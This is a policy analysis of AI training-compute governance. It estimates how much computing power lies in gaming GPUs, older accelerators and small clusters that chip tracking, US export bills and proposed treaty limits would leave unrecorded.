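# Gaming GPUs, older AI chips and the computing power that chip tracking leaves out

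## How AI training hardware is measured, recorded and found

Companies train large AI models on chips that do simple arithmetic very fast. The chips are expensive, very few firms can make them, and the biggest training runs use tens of thousands of them for weeks or months. Many proposals for governing AI would therefore have a government or an international inspectorate track the chips to learn who could train a powerful model. These proposals usually cover new datacenter chips in large installations. They leave out gaming graphics cards, older datacenter chips and small clusters, all of which can also train models. To judge how much this untracked hardware matters, we first need to know how much computation a training run uses.

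### Operations, speed and time

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds text through the model, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves it slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words. This stage is called pretraining. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* from a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

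Both stages consist of multiplications and additions, which are counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining, the count depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or part of a word) that passes through the model. Calculating the corrections takes about four more operations, for a total of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. INTELLECT-1, a small model by current standards, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the same figure. It was published by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI models and hardware.

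FLOP/s, with the extra letter, is a speed: operations per second. A chip's maker publishes a rated speed, and that rating is a ceiling. In a real run chips spend part of their time waiting for data from their own memory or for results from other chips. Utilization is the share of the rated speed that the run puts to use, and Epoch AI assumes 30% for a large modern site. The total is then a product of four numbers:

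total FLOP = number of chips × rated FLOP/s of each chip × utilization × seconds of running

Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 1,000 therefore has a combined rating of 9.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and delivers about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 30% utilization. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone willing to wait a year could do the same training run with little more than a quarter of the chips, which makes any rule that limits only the size of a cluster less effective.

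### How large the frontier runs are

Developers usually keep their training totals secret, so most public figures are outside estimates. The largest known run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the institute estimates that frontier language model runs have grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed the number of chips. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas for the run, its largest so far. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so a hundred days at 30% utilization would come to roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though the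 real total depends on how long the run lasted.

Anthropic's reported training compute is lower than most people had assumed. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took far less. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic once treated 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵.

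The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier guessed 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips. *Over eight months of progress in two* finds that number in line with the long-run trend. Because the other claim says only "most", both can be true if Mythos was one of the few large runs.

The table converts these totals into H100s, using the same 100 days and 30% utilization as the example above.

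| Run or limit | Total FLOP | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 23 |
| Threshold that Anthropic now recommends | 10²⁵ | 3,900 |
| Upper bound for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 39,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 195,000 |
| Greenblatt's guess for Claude Mythos | 10²⁷ | 390,000 |

Within a day of McCandlish's statement, users of the forum LessWrong were arguing over what it meant for hardware tracking. A pseudonymous user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. The user's example was Plan A, a proposal that would make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less hardware than the planners thought, unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that everything depends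 on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, he wrote, and newer methods have since cut the need by a factor of three, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it.

Nesov's inputs are guesses, but he is right to focus on how much hardware an evader would need. He estimates about 39,000 H100s running for a hundred days, which is a lot of hardware to acquire unnoticed. Another threefold gain in efficiency would reduce that to 13,000, so any conclusion about untracked chips may become outdated as efficiency improves.

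### Why a gaming card can train a model at all

Nvidia's datacenter GPUs descend from graphics chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. To draw a three-dimensional scene, a graphics chip performs the same few operations on millions of points at once. A neural network needs the same operations on millions of parameters at once, so hardware built for games also suited AI very well. Chips built for datacenters, or accelerators, have since diverged from gaming GPUs, but both can still do the arithmetic of training. The important differences are in speed, accelerator memory and interconnect.

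Using more cards can make up for slow ones, but a lack of memory is harder to overcome. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes before training adds any working data, while a gaming card holds a few tens of gigabytes at most. Accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that is also the most expensive component of the chip. An owner of gaming cards has to spread a large model over many of them, and the cards must then constantly exchange intermediate results. They do this over the interconnect, meaning the links inside a server, across a building or over the internet, each far slower than the one before. Gaming cards are weak at this communication, and their limited memory means they need more of it. Older accelerators such as Nvidia's A100 have the necessary memory and links, and fall behind mainly on speed.

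### The H100-equivalent and its weak spot

To add up chips of different kinds, analysts divide each chip's rated speed by that of an H100 and call the result H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Amazon's Trainium2 at about two-thirds of an H100.

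A chip has several rated speeds, depending on the precision of its arithmetic. Precision is the number of bits the chip uses for each number, and halving it roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI compares chips in 8-bit arithmetic because the large labs now widely use it, while the H100's 989 trillion operations per second is its 16-bit rating. For most pairs of chips the choice makes no difference, since both speeds double and the ratio stays the same. But Nvidia's new Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Nesov, so it is worth 2.2 times as many H100-equivalents in an 8-bit count as in a 16-bit one. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 has no faster 8-bit mode, so an 8-bit count cuts its H100-equivalent value by at least half. The 16-bit rating is the safer unit for a stock of old and mixed hardware, because most of that hardware can train in 16 bits.

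The H100-equivalent measures only computing speed, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. In November 2026 the institute introduced an index for running finished models that also counts memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Memory and communication can evidently change a result by a large factor even among chips designed for AI, so gaming cards rated at a thousand H100-equivalents may be much less useful than a thousand H100s.

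### Following the chips or finding the buildings

A government or inspector can learn about computing power in two ways, chip accounting and facility detection. Chip accounting means keeping records of which chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Facility detection means finding the places where chips run by looking for their buildings, cooling equipment, heat and electricity use.

Chip accounting requires a reliable initial count, continuous monitoring of the counted chips, and enough control of the supply chain to keep new chips from going uncounted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version, in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras. In the paper's high-tech version, the time a chip takes to respond to servers around the world is used to verify its rough location,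 which works only as long as nobody extracts the chip's secret key. This accounting is easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory. The chips also end up in few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, find that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

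Even so, chips go missing from the records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Estimates of legal production can be just as uncertain. You et al. found two counts of Huawei's AI chips for 2025, one of 200,000 from the US Commerce Department and one of about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. These gaps are far larger than 39,000 H100s, which is a quarter of one percent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in December 2025. An inspectorate with access to serial numbers would be far more accurate than analysts who work from revenue and press reports, but it would need to be orders of magnitude more accurate to detect a quantity that small.

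A count of AI hardware also depends on which chips it includes, and the rest go untracked. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers dedicated accelerators from the largest designers, starting in 2022 for Nvidia, so it leaves out gaming cards and Nvidia's earlier accelerators. Epoch AI chose that start date mainly because information on earlier years is scarcer, but also because computing power has grown so quickly that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the total. The start date is therefore reasonable for estimating the world's total computing power, but the tally helps little in estimating how much a determined buyer could assemble from the chips it leaves out.

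Facility detection works however an AI chip is defined, because a rack of gaming cards gives off heat like any other. It requires signs that stand out from ordinary industry, someone with the images or electricity records to notice them, and the authority to inspect the site. All of this is easier for larger sites, which Epoch AI tracks from satellite images and permits. For example, the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s and an electrical capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. At the same ratio, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would draw about 1.6 megawatts, less than many factories use.

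Scher and Thiergart would monitor both data centers and chips, but rely more on tracking the chips. They argue that covert data centers may be hard to detect, that the chip supply chain is narrow, and that improved methods of distributed training will let many separate sites act as one. But distributed training also weakens chip accounting as they expect governments to practice it. To keep the job manageable, a verification scheme would probably exempt chips that do not count as AI chips, and perhaps sites with only a few chips. Scher and Thiergart concede that distributed training could link sites of, say, 5,000 chips each, and that an agreement banning large training runs would push violators toward doing this. The narrow supply chain is also less helpful for tracking gaming cards, which come from a handful of factories, like other advanced chips, but are then sold through ordinary shops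 to millions of buyers.

Nuclear arms control faced a similar problem. Under the nonproliferation treaties, states declare their nuclear material and international inspectors check those declarations. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the early system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the search for secret sites by using tips from intelligence agencies and lowering the threshold for inspecting suspect locations. Baker is fairly hopeful that similar methods could work for AI. However, his cost estimate for inspections covers only large-scale AI development in data centers, and a footnote makes it conditional on commodity chips offering no loopholes.

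Whether they do offer one depends on whether hardware that chip accounting misses can add up to useful training capacity, and whether facility detection would then find it. Gathering the cards in one building allows fast links between them, but makes them easier to detect because it brings a large electricity bill and a great deal of heat. An owner can avoid both by scattering the cards, but then has to train over slow connections.

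## Deciding which hardware counts as untracked

Whether a chip is untracked depends on the rule an analyst applies, so the analyst has to choose a rule before counting. For example, Epoch AI's sales tally omits an A100 that an American university bought in 2021 because it is too old. US export law would control the chip's sale to China but does not affect it while it stays on campus. A treaty with a low size limit would require the chip to be registered if the same building held enough similar chips.

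Rules can leave out hardware because of its type, because its cluster is too small, or because it was sold before the records began. It helps to separate these groups because they contain very different stocks of hardware. A law that covers only datacenter products exempts every gaming card, even if 10,000 of them are in one warehouse. A minimum cluster size would bring that warehouse under the rules, but it would exempt even the newest accelerators if their owner has only a few. The stock of hardware sold before the records began can't grow, and it shrinks as chips fail and owners scrap them.

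### US export law and the gaming exemption

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricts exports of advanced chips to China and several other countries. It mainly measures chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 scores 15,824 (989 × 16), and the A100 scores 4,992. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, scores about 6,700 on its highest 16-bit rating, so a rule based on this score alone would treat it more strictly than an A100.

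Gaming cards get lighter treatment because of how their makers sell them. According to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written by the think tank IAPS during the debate over the bureau's 2025 budget, high-end gaming GPUs need a license for export to China, but the bureau can grant an exception because they are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". IAPS concluded that Chinese buyers had partial legal access to the cards and were probably already using some of them for AI.

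IAPS still advised the bureau to keep the distinction for now, because chip designers can tailor a product to stay under almost any technical limit, and IAPS knew of no technical definition robust enough to replace the commercial one. That is a good reason for an export regulator to keep the distinction, but the distinction is a serious problem for anyone trying to count computing power, since a card stays exempt when its buyer moves it into a data center. Nvidia's driver license forbids that use, but this creates no record of where the cards are.

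Congress is now close to writing the same distinction into law. In March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill against chip smuggling (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By mid-July, lawmakers were moving three China-focused export measures into the annual defense bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026), including a licensing measure called the AI OVERWATCH Act (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays the December 3 news that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee supports the measures, and Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. As of December 4, the final text was still to come, and existing controls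 still allowed Nvidia's H200 into China case by case.

Two June amendments from House members define which chips they would cover. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) would require a license for any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, and for slower chips that pack enough performance into a small area or have very fast memory or links. It exempts every chip "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", so an A100 would need a license but the faster RTX 5090 would not.

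Some old datacenter chips would also be left out. Nvidia's V100 scores 2,000, which is below the main limit, and neither its performance per square millimeter nor its bandwidth is high enough for it to be covered. Mast also set a lower limit for newer chips. The Commerce Department would have to refuse every license for chips that score 21,000 or more, or 4,800 or more if they were first marketed after January 1, 2026. The H100 falls between the two figures, so it would remain eligible for a license, while an equally fast new chip would not.

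A license system records sales to a few countries. Only the chip security measure would create something like a register. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require exported datacenter chips to have a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them, and the Commerce Department could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Permitted mechanisms include periodic audits, attestations by a trusted company, and location checks based on response time. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections are only one of about four options in the committee's version, and that Commerce would choose among them.

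The Semiconductor Industry Association called the location-tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. However, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips' locations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Even if the mechanisms worked perfectly, the record would have large gaps. Huizenga's text says it does not direct the department to require mechanisms for chips outside the AI datacenter market, or to apply any of its requirements inside the United States. Most of the world's new computing power goes to the United States, so the domestic exclusion alone leaves out most of the newest accelerators. The duty to fit a mechanism also arises only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so a chip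 already installed in Malaysia could stay there without one, although the department would have the power to verify its location.

The exemption for gaming cards has also become firmer. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee defined the covered products by their export classification and allowed, but did not require, the department to narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centers. The 2026 amendment includes that limit in its text.

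The bills aim to keep the best chips away from China, and a register of American gaming computers would not help with that, so these omissions are not an oversight by Congress. But the bills are a poor basis for an international agreement on AI training, which would need information about hardware in every country, including the United States.

### A limit on clusters

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft such an agreement in full. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward AI far smarter than humans. Their draft would regulate clusters by total capacity because they see no clear line between AI chips and other chips.

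Their central term is the covered chip cluster: any set of AI chips with more computing speed or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. That means more than 15,824 trillion FLOP/s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes. Chips belong to the same networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- they are physically in the same place;
- the bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
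- they are networked to perform workloads together.

Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would also file a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. The draft covers chips made with manufacturing processes as old as 28 nanometers, which includes the V100 and earlier generations, so a chip's age would make almost no difference. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

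Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 partly to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A link of 25 gigabits per second is faster than internet connections outside data centers. They write that nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old gaming consoles. They also considered how hard small clusters are to find, and they acknowledge that the limit might have to fall to 8.

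The co-location condition covers more hardware than these reasons suggest. The draft gives three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building as one example of a covered cluster, without mentioning how they are connected. By that logic, an esports arena with 60 high-end gaming computers could be a covered cluster, even if nobody there has trained a model. The bandwidth condition has a similar problem if it adds up separate connections, because 26 homes with one-gigabit lines together exceed 25 gigabits per second.

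Pooling cards over the internet would be illegal under the draft once the total passed the limit, because the condition about shared workloads sets no minimum bandwidth. But no record would show who held the cards before they were pooled. Governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, which is roughly three to six RTX 4090s, depending on the rating, so someone who bought one or two at a time would not be recorded. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every loose chip because they expect few to remain once governments have cataloged the clusters. That is plausible for H100s, which are mostly in data centers, but gaming cards are designed for use outside clusters.

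Scher and colleagues' draft also leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex that negotiators would write later. Its own definition begins with chips "designed primarily for AI computations", then adds GPUs in general and hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. A separate article would have inspectors follow all newly made AI chips until they reach declared clusters. That article seems to end the sale of new gaming GPUs to households if they count as AI chips. Otherwise, factories can keep shipping them by the million untracked.

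### How many cards reach the limit

Any limit set in the tens of AI chips will also have to cover consumer hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the same computing power as 33 H100s. They argue that to verify how anyone uses tens of AI chips, a government would have to make sure that nobody secretly assembles 100 gaming GPUs. At their ratio, 48 gaming GPUs equal 16 H100s.

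The ratio depends on which rated speed is used. Baker and colleagues used 8-bit integer arithmetic, in which Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 661 trillion operations per second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion. For 16-bit arithmetic, the RTX 4090 has two ratings, because a chip multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running total, and its speed can depend on whether it holds that total in 16 bits or 32. Training normally uses 32-bit totals because 16-bit totals lose small contributions. The H100 is equally fast with either, but Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed with 32-bit totals. The RTX 4090 is therefore rated at 330 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit totals and 165 trillion with 32-bit totals, so 100 of them equal 33 H100s in the first case and 17 in the second.

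The table applies both tests in the MIRI draft to several cards, using Nvidia's published specifications but excluding the higher figures it advertises for sparse data. The last column gives the combined speed, in H100-equivalents, of the smallest group of cards that reaches either limit.

| Card | Rated 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Cards to reach the speed limit | Cards to reach the memory limit | Combined speed at the first limit |
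|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 80 GB | 989 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| A100, 80 GB | 312 | 51 | 16 | 5 |
| A100, 40 GB | 312 | 51 | 32 | 10 |
| V100, 32 GB | 125 | 127 | 40 | 5 |
| V100, 16 GB | 125 | 127 | 80 | 10 |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB, 16-bit totals | 330 | 48 | 54 | 16 |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB, 32-bit totals | 165 | 96 | 54 | 9 |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB, 16-bit totals | 419 | 38 | 40 | 16 |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB, 32-bit totals | 210 | 76 | 40 | 8 |

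On speed alone, the choice of rating doubles the number of RTX 4090s that an owner may keep, from 48 to 96. The draft's formula mentions only the bit length of the numbers that the chip multiplies, which favors the higher rating and therefore the lower count. With the memory test included, the choice of rating raises the limit only from 48 to 54 cards for the RTX 4090 and from 38 to 40 for the RTX 5090.

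The memory test restricts old accelerators most, because they have a lot of memory for their speed. Sixteen 80-gigabyte A100s reach the limit with only five H100-equivalents of computing speed. A proposal that counted only speed would let an owner keep 50 of them. Scher and colleagues included memory to prevent illicit distributed training across many groups of chips below the limit, since a group with less memory can hold less of the model.

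Gaming cards also weaken the argument from cost. At Nvidia's launch price of $1,599, 54 RTX 4090s cost about $86,000, about a sixth of the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s. Few hobbyists spend that much, but a small company, a university department or a gaming café easily could.

### What an exempt cluster could train

The draft ties its size limit to limits on the total computation used in training. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a tenth of the threshold that Anthropic now recommends for regulation and slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither.

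Scher and colleagues chose the cluster size so that exempt hardware could reach the lower threshold easily and the upper one only with great patience. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's rated speed, and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then deliver

16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that speed they perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. With 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilization, the same cluster would need 24 days for 10²² FLOP and almost seven years for 10²⁴. Sixteen A100s, which have no 8-bit floating-point mode, would take nearly 13 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP even at 50% utilization.

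A single exempt cluster is thus poorly suited to training a large model from scratch, but much better suited to modifying an existing one. The draft sets a lower threshold for the ban, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of models that existed before the agreement, because developers have already released many powerful models for anyone to download. Sixteen H100s reach that total in 73 days on the draft's own assumptions, so an owner could break this rule on hardware that no inspector had registered. Scher and colleagues do not give the 73-day figure when they explain the cluster limit.

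### Other proposed limits

Most other proposals would exempt far more hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical limits. The four are the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table converts their speed limits into equivalent hardware, using 16-bit ratings. The RTX 4090 figures are ranges because the card has two ratings, and they don't account for memory.

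| Proposal | Cluster speed that triggers oversight (FLOP/s) | In H100s | In RTX 4090s | Cluster speed banned outright (FLOP/s) | Training total banned (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | 48–96 | none | 10²⁴ |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 300–600 | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 3,000–6,000 | 10²⁰ | 10²⁷ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | – | – | none | 10²⁵ |

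The highest trigger is more than 60 times the lowest, so a cluster of 500 H100s would be a serious violation under one proposal and unremarkable under another. Miotti and Aguirre would both require a license for training above 10²⁵ FLOP. At 30% utilization, a cluster just under Miotti's speed limit would take more than ten years to reach that total, while one just under Aguirre's would take 13 months. The run would still be illegal without a license, but the cluster's owner would not have had to declare the hardware.

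Koopmanschap and Barten exclude gaming GPUs and ordinary processors, and leave to later research whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. The exclusion affects one of their more hopeful conclusions, that governments could track newly made chips even under a very low limit because so few firms supply advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The RTX 4090 and 5090 use neither, so monitoring those suppliers would miss them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that progress in hardware and in training over slow connections could lead violators to use gaming cards.

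Baker and colleagues avoid most of the problem by covering only thousands of high-end AI chips running for months, a scope they chose partly to keep inspectors away from consumer hardware. They would treat chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them, so spreading cards out would not by itself exempt them. But they do not settle which chips count. They list A100s, RTX 5090s and smaller data centers as edge cases, and warn that today's industrial hardware may later become consumer hardware.

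These rules overlap too little for any one of them to define untracked hardware for every purpose. An upper estimate would include all gaming cards, accelerators from before 2022, and newer accelerators in clusters below 16 H100-equivalents. If governments adopted something like the MIRI draft and enforced it fully, large collections of gaming cards and old accelerators would drop out of that total. Under the American bills, those collections would still count, except for any older accelerators covered by export tracking.

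## Estimating how much computing power the untracked hardware holds

Nobody counts the world's gaming cards, the accelerators sold before 2022, or the newer accelerators in small clusters. An analyst can estimate their total computing power from sales figures, but has to guess how many units people have thrown away and, for gaming cards, how fast the average one is. The estimates below are for the end of 2025, the last date that Epoch AI's ownership data cover, and a later comparison extends them to December 2026.

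### The calculation

For each model and year of sale, the analyst works out

H100-equivalents = units shipped × share still working × rated FLOP/s of one unit ÷ 989 trillion

and then adds up the results. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 226,000 A100s in the second quarter of 2022. At 312 trillion FLOP/s each, they equaled about 71,000 H100s when new. If four in five still worked at the end of 2025, 57,000 H100-equivalents were left.

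This method works well for accelerators, because Epoch AI has separate figures for each model. Its 90% intervals for most chips run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it. For gaming cards, the public figures are totals for the whole market, so the estimate has to use one average for dozens of models.

### Gaming cards

The usual source for graphics card shipments is Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics market. It counts boards, which are separate graphics cards that plug into a computer. *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) reports that 12.0 million boards shipped in the third quarter of 2025. Shipments in the same quarter were 12.7 million in 2021, according to TechPowerUp, and 8.1 million in 2024, according to GFreeman in *JPR*. Ten million a quarter, or 40 million a year, is a reasonable average that includes the slump of 2022 and 2023.

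If a card stays in use for five years, sales of 40 million a year sustain a stock of 200 million. Peddie forecasts a smaller installed base of 152 million boards at the end of 2029. He expects sales to stay almost flat until then, so today's base should be of similar size, which implies a service life of just under four years. A year earlier, his firm forecast 119 million for the end of 2028, so its forecasts aren't very stable. I use 120 million as the low case, 150 million as the central case and 200 million as the high case.

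The count includes boards that go to workstations, servers and mining farms but excludes laptops, whose graphics chips are slower and can't be moved to another machine. It is much smaller than the count in Peddie's *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter*, which reports 76.6 million GPUs shipped in the same quarter and projects an installed base of nearly 3 billion by 2029. Most of those are small graphics units inside ordinary processors and add almost no training capacity.

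The best public source on the mix of models is the monthly hardware survey on Steam, Valve's PC game store. Steam asks a sample of users for permission to record what is in their computers, and Valve publishes the results as percentages. Valve does not publish the number of cards behind each percentage, so an analyst has to assume a number of users. Valve reported 132 million monthly players for 2021, and Steam has grown since, so 150 million is a fair assumption. One percent of the survey then represents 1.5 million cards. This equals the central figure for boards only by coincidence, since many Steam users play on laptops and many boards are in computers without Steam. The survey also misses cards installed in AI servers, which are the ones an inspector would most want to know about.

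Most of the cards in the survey are mainstream models. The RTX 4060, a typical one, does about 60 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit totals and 30 trillion with the 32-bit totals normally used in training, according to Nvidia's specifications. Top cards are more than five times as fast, and many older ones have no special circuits for AI arithmetic. An average of 35 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit totals seems about right, but it is a judgment about the mix of cards and could easily be off by a third. Ratings for Nvidia cards cover nearly the whole market, since Nvidia had 92% of board shipments in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia dominates discrete GPU market*.

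The central estimate is then

150 million × 35 ÷ 989 ≈ 5.3 million H100-equivalents

The total falls to 3.0 million if there are 120 million cards averaging 25 trillion FLOP/s, and rises to 14.2 million if there are 200 million cards and the higher rating for 16-bit totals is used.

Only a small part of this computing power is in cards with 24 gigabytes of memory or more, which are much better suited to large models. Recent Steam surveys have put the RTX 4090 at close to 1% of machines. If the RTX 3090 and RTX 5090 together account for another 1%, there are about 3 million such cards, and they provide just under half a million H100-equivalents. They would then make up 2% of the cards and nearly a tenth of the computing power.

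### The shortage of 2026

Gaming cards became harder to buy in 2026 because AI data centers were buying so many of the memory chips that the cards need. In late 2025, I-Connect007's *3Q25 GPU Shipments Up 2.5% as Data Center GPUs Surge 145%* quoted Peddie naming memory prices as one of the things that had already upset the market's planning.

Full-year card shipments for 2026 are not out yet, so this estimate assumes a 40% fall as a severe case. New cards are faster than the average card in use, at perhaps 45 trillion FLOP/s, so a normal year's 40 million would add about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. A 40% fall would remove 0.7 million of that. Shipments of Google's AI chips alone make up for that loss in about a month. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) puts them at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

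A shortage would hardly reduce the existing stock, because people who can't find a new card keep their old one. It matters more to someone trying to buy thousands of cards at once. The shortage is probably also worst for the cards with the most memory, which are the ones such a buyer would want.

### Accelerators sold before 2022

Epoch AI's current data on Nvidia sales start in 2022, but an older Epoch AI dataset covers Nvidia's datacenter chips by generation from 2017 to 2024. The table shows each generation's share of those chips' total computing power in the last quarter of each year.

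| Year | Volta (V100) | Ampere (A100) | Hopper (H100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74% | 24% | 0% |
| 2021 | 33% | 66% | 0% |
| 2022 | 12% | 87% | 0% |
| 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% |
| 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% |

A generation of chips typically drops below half of total computing power about four years after its introduction. Very little of this decline comes from chips wearing out. The A100 generation had almost the same computing power at the end of 2024 as two years earlier, but its share fell because Nvidia had sold so many H100s in the meantime.

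In the older dataset, chips that Nvidia sold by the end of 2021 came to about 310,000 H100-equivalents for the A100 generation, or roughly a million A100s, and 110,000 for the V100 generation. The A100 figure may be too high, because the same dataset shows that generation growing by about 590,000 H100-equivalents in 2022 and 2023, while Epoch AI's newer sales data show only 320,000, from about a million chips. The newer figures are probably better where they exist, since the mix of models in the older dataset was inferred from a sample of known clusters that covered around a fifth of the total.

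The number of these chips that still work is harder to estimate. Epoch AI found estimates of average lifespan from three years to more than nine, and settled on five, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The low end comes from a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, where researchers recorded one failure per GPU every 2.9 years. The high end comes from Meta, which had 268 GPU failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or one per GPU every nine years. Many of those failures did not destroy the chip, so Epoch AI treats both numbers as lower bounds on lifespan. Assuming five years may therefore underestimate how many old chips still work.

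On that assumption, about 63% of the A100s sold before 2022 and a quarter of the V100s still worked at the end of 2025, for a total of 220,000 H100-equivalents. A nine-year average gives about 420,000. A three-year average, combined with a lower estimate of A100 sales, gives only 30,000.

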